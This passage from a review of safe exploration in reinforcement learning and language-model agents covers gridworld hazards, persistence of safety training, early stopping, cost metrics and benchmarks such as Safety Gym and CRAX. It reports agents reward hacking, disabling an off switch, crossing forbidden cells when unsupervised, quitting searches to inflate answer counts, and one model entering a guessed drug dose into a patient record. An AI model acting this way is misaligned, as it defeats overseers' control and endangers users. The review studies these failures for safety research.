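| Grid and hazard | With warnings | Reward only | Fixed instructions |
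|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects: pushing a box into a corner for good | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off Switch: disabling a tile that can stop the agent | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent Supervisor: crossing a forbidden cell | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat Race: going round the track the wrong way | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and Gold: an item that makes later moves random | 44 | 44 | −4 |

With warnings, the agents had a median of zero dangerous steps in every grid by the last round. They often wrote precise rules. In Side Effects, one agent wrote that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous but entering it from the west was safe.

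Gallego argues that reviewing rewards alone makes agents less safe, because they use the review to justify reward hacking. Side Effects fits this account, since the unsafe route earned 45 visible points and the safe one 43. Boat Race fits it less well, because the agents that went the wrong way had a median visible reward of −5, compared with 10 for those that went the right way. They gave up reward as well as safety, and seem to have misunderstood the game. In Whisky and Gold, reviewing rewards was enough to solve the problem.

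The results also depend on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, warnings gave a higher median score than reward alone in only two of the five grids. But both models had stopped triggering warnings by the end of training in all five of Gallego's text scenarios, which included a database migration and a software release.

False alarms on half of all safe steps lowered the average score by only 15 per cent, with no loss in Off Switch and a 59 per cent loss in Absent Supervisor. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which are probably more serious because the agent cannot write a rule about a hazard it is never warned about.

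An agent usually has to do something dangerous before it receives a warning, so training should take place in a sandbox. The method needs very few such actions, though, since the agents learned safe behaviour within 5 to 15 episodes. People can also read the rules and correct them before the agent is deployed. Written rules do not fade the way a network's memory of a hazard can, but each review replaces the whole list, so the model could drop an old rule by mistake.

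### Does safety training survive later training?

Developers often train a model to be safe and then train it further to be useful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) measures how much of the safety remains. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say what the new dose should be.

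Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two recorded attempts. Half of the tasks served for training and half for testing. Let S be the safety score after safety training alone, H the score after helpfulness training alone, and SH the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The share of the safety gain that persists is

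$$\frac{SH - H}{S - H}$$

If the three scores were S = 2.5, H = 1.5 and SH = 2.34, the share would be 84 per cent. Plaut also found an average of 84 per cent at both training strengths tested. Individual models ranged from 64 to 105 per cent, and a value above 100 probably reflects noise. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

Before the extra safety training, the models were unsafe and tended to act at the first opportunity. Given the request about the drug, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After the training, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

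This result differs from earlier work on chatbots, where a little further training could stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Plaut also cites studies of search agents in which later training weakened refusals. Both findings can be true because refusing a harmful request and checking a vague one are different skills.

Plaut's agents learned from recorded examples and did not explore during training. Reinforcement learning may reduce safety faster, because it lets an agent find new ways to earn reward. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. Across all the training setups, models that gained more safety generally lost more helpfulness, even when Plaut trained for both at once.

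### Finishing too soon

A language-model agent that decides when to submit its work has the same incentives to quit as a robot with a Done action. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that step penalties can also lead a model to quit its written reasoning early. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) describes phone-operating agents that learn to give up early when rewards are rare, and its training method penalizes early exits more heavily than late ones. Neither paper reports how often this happens.

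*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which one agent searches for information and learns only from whether the final answer is right. On a fixed set of 1,000 questions, the agent made no searches in 0.5 per cent of runs at training step 300 and in 100 per cent at step 400. Over the same period, the share of runs that produced an answer rose from 49.9 to 99.3 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 26.0 to 21.8 per cent. A designer tracking only how many runs produced an answer would have seen a large improvement. The experiment does not isolate which training choice caused the agent to stop searching.

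Results from other systems are mixed. After reinforcement learning, the search agent in *KARL* (2026) sometimes stopped early, once after 13 queries and without an answer, but at other times searched longer to verify its results. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 per cent of episodes. That figure comes without a comparison to the same agents before training. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average number of steps by 8.4 per cent and the success rate by more than 7 per cent.

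The opposite failure occurred early in the training of *SWE-Master* (2026), when a coding agent sometimes kept writing and changing tests without ever submitting its work. It earned no reward even for good partial solutions, and training eventually collapsed. The remedy was to submit the work automatically when time ran out, for a reduced reward.

Finished agents differ widely in how often they stop too early. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build a whole software project, one model stopped too early on 49.0 per cent of its tasks and another on none. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), agents chose to stop in 65.6 per cent of runs on one benchmark, after using a median of 32 per cent of the allotted budget. These figures cannot show whether reinforcement learning produced the habit, because imitation can produce it too. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained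 a web agent on short exercises, and its new skills carried over to full tasks only after the team added a planner that split each task into short steps.

### What has carried over from games and robotics

Of the methods from safe reinforcement learning, filters have carried over best to language-model agents. Examples include DeepSeek's network lists and the guards described by Kovalenko and Redchych, which give each tool call only the permissions it needs or block calls whose effects are hard to reverse. These guards lack the proofs that come with a robot's shield, because nobody has a complete model of what a shell command can do. Research on side effects and reversibility also began in reinforcement learning, but for language models, researchers have mostly used it to test finished agents.

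Many training programs penalize a model for drifting from its starting version, which is partly like keeping an agent close to a trusted policy. Verma warns that if this penalty is too weak, the reward can keep rising while performance on separate tests falls. However, the starting version is not a safe fallback, as Plaut's models were unsafe before the extra training began.

Penalties for harmful tool calls have worked less well. Kovalenko and Redchych trained models to avoid specific bad calls, but on new tasks this added nothing to what the models had already learned from good examples. Their experiment used recorded examples, so a penalty during reinforcement learning might work better.

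None of the training systems described here uses a cost budget with an adjustable multiplier, although one would be easy to set up by having the sandbox assign a cost to every unapproved deletion or payment. None keeps a permanent store of past accidents for the agent to practise on, either. ROME's tasks with planted hazards come closest, and the team could build more of them from its incident logs.

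Methods that gradually widen a region of safe actions will be harder to transfer because they rely on similar actions having similar results. Two commands that differ by a single character can do very different things, so a designer would first need a way to measure the similarity of commands by what they do rather than how they are spelled.

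## Measuring whether the exploration was safe

*CRAX* compares four methods for training a simulated humanoid to run without breaking a speed limit, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Three of the four exceeded the budget during training, but all four ended within it, so a table of final scores would list them all as safe. For one of the three, P3O, the average overshoot across the run was larger than the budget. If every episode had lasted its full 2,000 steps, the 500-million-step run would have contained 250,000 episodes and accumulated more than six million units of cost above the budget.

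### Four measures of harm during training

Let c_t be the cost at training step t, N the number of steps in the run, C_i the total cost of episode i, M the number of episodes and d the budget. Four measures describe the run as a whole:

$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t \qquad\qquad \text{cost per step} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$$

$$\text{average overshoot} = \frac{1}{M\,d}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(C_i-d,\ 0) \qquad\qquad \text{worst episode} = \max_i\, C_i$$

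If each violation has a cost of 1, the total cost is the number of violations. An average overshoot of 0.5 means that episodes exceeded the budget by half its size on average, counting those within budget as zero.

The measures can disagree. Suppose three agents each train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25.

| | Steady | Spikes | Bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each episode | 20 | 400 in every 20th, otherwise 0 | 200 in the first 100, then 0 |
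| Total cost | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per step | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Average overshoot | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Worst episode | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| Average cost of last 100 episodes | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The agent with the bad start has the best final score. Total cost and cost per step do not distinguish the three agents, but the overshoot and the worst episode show that only the steady agent stayed within its budget.

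Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless recommend cost per step as the main measure of safety during training. The measure allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, and a lower value means that fewer unsafe things happened. They also prefer to count all costs, not only those above the budget, because equal costs usually carry equal risk. They acknowledge that the measure hides oscillation and that a much longer run can average away a bad start. If the third agent in the table trained for another 9,000 episodes without incurring any cost, its cost per step would fall from 0.020 to 0.002, but its total cost would still be 20,000.

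Averaging costs before calculating overshoot can also hide spikes. If the designer first averages the costs over batches of 100 episodes, the second agent's overshoot drops from 0.75 to 0, because every batch averages 20. *CRAX* calculates overshoot from average costs, so its figures could miss spikes like these. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* instead reports the share of individual episodes that exceed the budget and the average excess among those episodes. These are 5 per cent and 375 for the second agent, and 10 per cent and 175 for the third.

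The choice of episodes matters as much as the formula. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safe exploration should include everything the agent did during training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports results from ten evaluation episodes after each training update. Such tests often leave out exploratory noise, which may have caused many of the violations during training. *CSPO* measures how often the average cost exceeds the budget and how long the agent takes to recover. It excludes the first 30 per cent of training, so the agent with the bad start would have a perfect record.

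### How short episodes flatter an agent

An agent that commits 2 violations per 1,000 steps averages 2 per episode when episodes last 1,000 steps, but only 0.1 when they last 50. Ending episodes early, by choosing Done too soon or repeatedly falling over, can therefore make an agent appear 20 times safer when violations are counted per episode, even though its rate per step is the same.

An agent can also meet its cost budget by having shorter episodes. With a cost of 0.1 per step, it exceeds a budget of 25 if its episodes last longer than 250 steps on average. If they average 200 steps, its average cost is 20 and it stays within the budget.

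Violations per episode can also rise when an agent becomes safer. Suppose an agent's episodes at first last 50 steps, with 4 violations per 1,000 steps, and later last 1,000 steps, with 1 violation per 1,000. Violations per episode rise from 0.2 to 1, although the violation rate per step falls by three quarters.

Recording why each episode ended helps explain such changes. *SafeExplorer* (2026) assigns its constrained baselines a cost of 1 when a fall ends an episode and 0 when time runs out. This separates falls from timeouts, but it also caps each episode's cost at 1. An agent that falls every 50 steps and one that falls every 1,000 steps both average one fall per episode, although the first falls 20 times as often per step.

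Cost per step also has a weakness, because an agent can lower it by standing still. Suppose that in 1,000 steps, one robot completes ten deliveries with two violations, and another completes one delivery with one violation. The second robot has half as many violations per step but five times as many per delivery. A designer who needs a fixed number of deliveries should prefer the first.

### What a run without a catastrophe proves

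For catastrophes, the count is often zero, and the question is how large the risk could still be. If each episode independently has a probability p of a catastrophe, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n episodes without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a fallback policy, 300 such episodes show only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, which could still mean almost ten catastrophes in the next thousand episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million episodes without a catastrophe. If one catastrophe occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 episodes.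 *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

The limit applies only to episodes like the ones in the sample. If 300 clean episodes lasted 50 steps each, they contain 15,000 steps, and the limit is about one catastrophe per 5,000 steps. At that rate, a 1,000-step episode would have an 18 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or sex in drug trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If only 30 of a robot's 300 clean test drives were at night, the limit for night driving is about 10 per cent.

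Repeated tests in the same place are not fully independent. If the 300 episodes took place in ten houses and the layout of the house determines whether the robot falls down the stairs, the sample is effectively ten houses. The upper limit on the share of dangerous houses is then 26 per cent.

A count of zero may also mean that harm occurred but nobody detected it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If a robot's sensors detect only half of catastrophes, the limit doubles to 6/n.

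### Why the bound fails while the agent is learning

The calculation assumes that p stays constant, but a learning agent changes its policy throughout the run. If p_i is the risk in episode i, the chance of a clean run is the product of (1 − p_i) over all episodes. A clean run therefore bounds the average risk of the past policies at about 3/n, but not the risk of the latest one.

For example, suppose an agent's risk is 0.1 per cent per episode for 290 episodes. It then discovers a faster route on which the risk is 20 per cent, and takes it for ten episodes. The chance that all 300 episodes are clean is

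$$0.999^{290}\times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.08$$

This is above 5 per cent, so a record with no catastrophes cannot rule out such a change. The average risk over the run is 0.76 per cent, within the 1 per cent limit, but the next episode has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

To bound the risk of the final policy, the designer has to stop the learning and test a fixed copy. If the designer chooses that copy by its test results, those results are weaker evidence that it is safe. A policy with a true risk of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests. If the designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The chosen policy therefore needs a fresh set of tests.

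*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates policy selection from testing. It uses ten-episode evaluations to select one policy from each of ten training runs, then tests each selected policy on 1,000 episodes. If all 10,000 test episodes were free of violations, the upper bound on risk would be 0.03 per cent for the average of the ten policies, but 0.3 per cent for each individual policy. The paper therefore reports the lowest safety rate among the ten runs, the overall rate, and the largest violation in any test episode.

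*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) found that random tests can miss rare catastrophic failures entirely, sometimes even when testing uses as much computation as training. It proposes learning which situations cause failures in related but less robust agents, then testing the final agent in similar situations. This method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. The failure data can come from the training run itself, so designers can use records of early accidents to choose harder tests.

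### From Safety Gym to CRAX

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for measuring safety during training. A simple rolling robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot had to reach targets, press buttons or push a box. The arena could contain danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. By default, any step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1. The layout changed in every episode, so an agent could not memorize a safe route. There were 18 environments with hazards and nine without. In the tests by Ray and colleagues, episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the limit on average cost was 25 per episode, or 0.025 per step.

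Their results show that an agent can be safer at the end of training than it was over training as a whole. Across the 18 environments, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier finished with only 2.6 per cent of ordinary PPO's excess cost, but its cost per step over all of training was 24.5 per cent of ordinary PPO's. It earned 24 per cent of ordinary PPO's reward. Constrained Policy Optimization earned 78 per cent of the reward but still had 59 per cent of the excess cost at the end. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian agent met its budget fairly closely but earned almost no reward, because it had not learned to walk to its targets.

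*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt these tasks and added robots, camera images, speed limits, tasks for several agents and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. *SB-TRPO* (2025) summarizes the costs for a selection of the tasks, which penalize touching hazards, displacing objects, leaving a safe region and breaking speed limits. In one of the hand tasks, the cost is 1 whenever a finger joint bends more than 10 degrees to either side.

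Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. In the speed-limit tasks, the Lagrangian version of PPO reduced cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent compared with ordinary PPO. The researchers also recorded how often the cost was far above or far below the budget during training, which shows oscillation that an average would hide. The Lagrangian method spent more time at both extremes than Constrained Policy Optimization, and PID control reduced the time spent far above the budget.

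*CRAX*, which appeared in June 2026, runs its simulations on graphics processors. Its full set of experiments takes two weeks on one processor, compared with an estimated year or so on Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels and a budget of 25 per episode. The last column divides that budget by the length of a full episode.

| Task | What the agent must do | What adds cost | Steps | Budget per step |
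|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach a series of targets | Touching obstacles or entering danger zones | 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Circle | Follow a circular path | Leaving the arena or entering a danger zone | 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Push | Push a block to a target | Touching obstacles or entering danger zones | 2,000 | 0.0125 |
| Velocity | Run forward | Breaking a speed limit | 2,000 | 0.0125 |
| Height | Move forward while crouching | Rising above a height limit | 1,000 | 0.025 |
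| Pathway | Walk along a path | Stepping in danger zones, or falling | 2,000 | 0.0125 |
| Lift | Walk with some feet raised | Putting a restricted foot down | 500 | 0.05 |
| Reach | Touch a target with a robot arm | Moving the arm over a danger zone | 200 | 0.125 |

Comparisons of overshoot in *CRAX* are more reliable within a task than across tasks. *CRAX* treats overshoot as directly comparable across tasks because the budget is always 25, but the Reach budget allows ten times as much cost per step as the Push budget, and the costs measure different things.

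### Which methods learned fastest and which overshot most

CRAX measures learning speed as the average reward over the whole run divided by the best final reward that any constrained method achieved on the task. A method that reaches a good policy early scores close to 1. The table shows this score averaged over the easiest level of all eight tasks, where the paper reports that average, and the results for the humanoid with the speed limit. PPO-Lag is PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, and PPO-PID adds PID control.

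| Method | Average learning speed | Humanoid: over budget in training? | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 0.59 | Yes, by more than the whole budget on average | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.51 | Yes | 12.0 | 2,443 |
| PPO-PID | 0.48 | Yes, but less than PPO-Lag | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| FOCOPS | Not stated | No | 3.1 | 228 |

P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. It also had the largest overshoot on every task where any method exceeded the budget, except Circle. P3O raises its penalty gradually while the agent is over budget. In these tests the penalty started at 0.01 and grew by 10 per cent at a time, so it needed about 48 increases to reach 1. That slow start may explain both the fast learning and the overshoot. On the humanoid task, P3O had more violations than the Lagrangian methods but did not find a better final policy.

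FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can change the policy, learned fastest on Reach, Goal and Push. On the humanoid task it stayed within the budget throughout but barely learned to run. An episode in this task ends when the humanoid falls, and a fall has no cost, so a low cost per episode could mean either that the humanoid moves slowly or that it soon falls over. The average episode length would show which.

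On Height and Pathway, no method exceeded the budget at any point. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, also finished within the budget, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, so staying within budget on these two tasks is no evidence that the safety methods work.

The ranking by speed may depend on the settings. When the researchers limited the policy to smaller changes at each update, the final rewards of P3O and both Lagrangian methods on Push rose from 25–34 to about 81, while costs stayed close to 25. FOCOPS had scored about 50. A strict pass mark can also exaggerate small differences. On Goal, PPO-Lag passed with a cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS failed with 25.1.

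The number of training runs matters too. With three runs per method, as Ray and colleagues used, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the final score averaged 40 per cent of the score in either direction. With five runs, it averaged 22 per cent. On Reach and Push, three runs happened to agree closely, which made the interval narrow, but later runs showed that it was misleading.

### What simulated costs leave out

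If every unsafe contact has a cost of 1, brushing against a vase counts as much as driving into a pillar. Graded costs avoid this but require choosing a scale. In the Pathway task, the cost of a step grows with the square of how far the foot is inside the danger zone, so a hundred steps a tenth of the way in have the same total cost as one step in the centre. This scale may be reasonable if the danger zone represents soft ground, but not if it represents a live cable.

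In most of these simulators, damage also disappears when the episode ends, whereas a real vase stays broken and a bent wheel makes the next drive more dangerous. The cost functions for hazards and speeding usually omit these lasting effects. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not fully cover the constraints that matter when robots work with people, and that results may not transfer to complex real applications.

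Simulated robots also tend to have better information and more predictable bodies than real ones. By default, CRAX agents receive distance readings for nearby hazards. When they received small camera images instead, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the agents received less reward and had more trouble staying within the budget. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) adds repeatable disturbances to a robot's controls, sensor readings and mass. A designer can use these to check whether a policy that is safe in the standard simulator still works with a heavier load or a noisy sensor.

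### What to report about a training run

- The exact definition of each cost, and how reliably the sensors or observers detect it.
- The total cost and the total number of steps, including pretraining, data collection and any tuning runs on the real machine.
- The cost per step and per completed task, with separate figures for early and late training.
- The length of episodes over the course of training, and how many ended in success, failure, a timeout or the agent's own decision to stop.
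- The average overshoot, the worst episode, and the number of episodes behind each average.
- The results of every training run, including the worst, and of an agent trained without safety measures.
- How often a filter, fallback policy or person stepped in.
- The number and conditions of the tests on the fixed final policy, with an upper limit on the catastrophe rate even if the count is zero.
- A description of each type of failure and how often it occurred, as *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends. In its example, six policies trained on the same data had to handle a bowl. One missed the bowl nine times, while three others never did.
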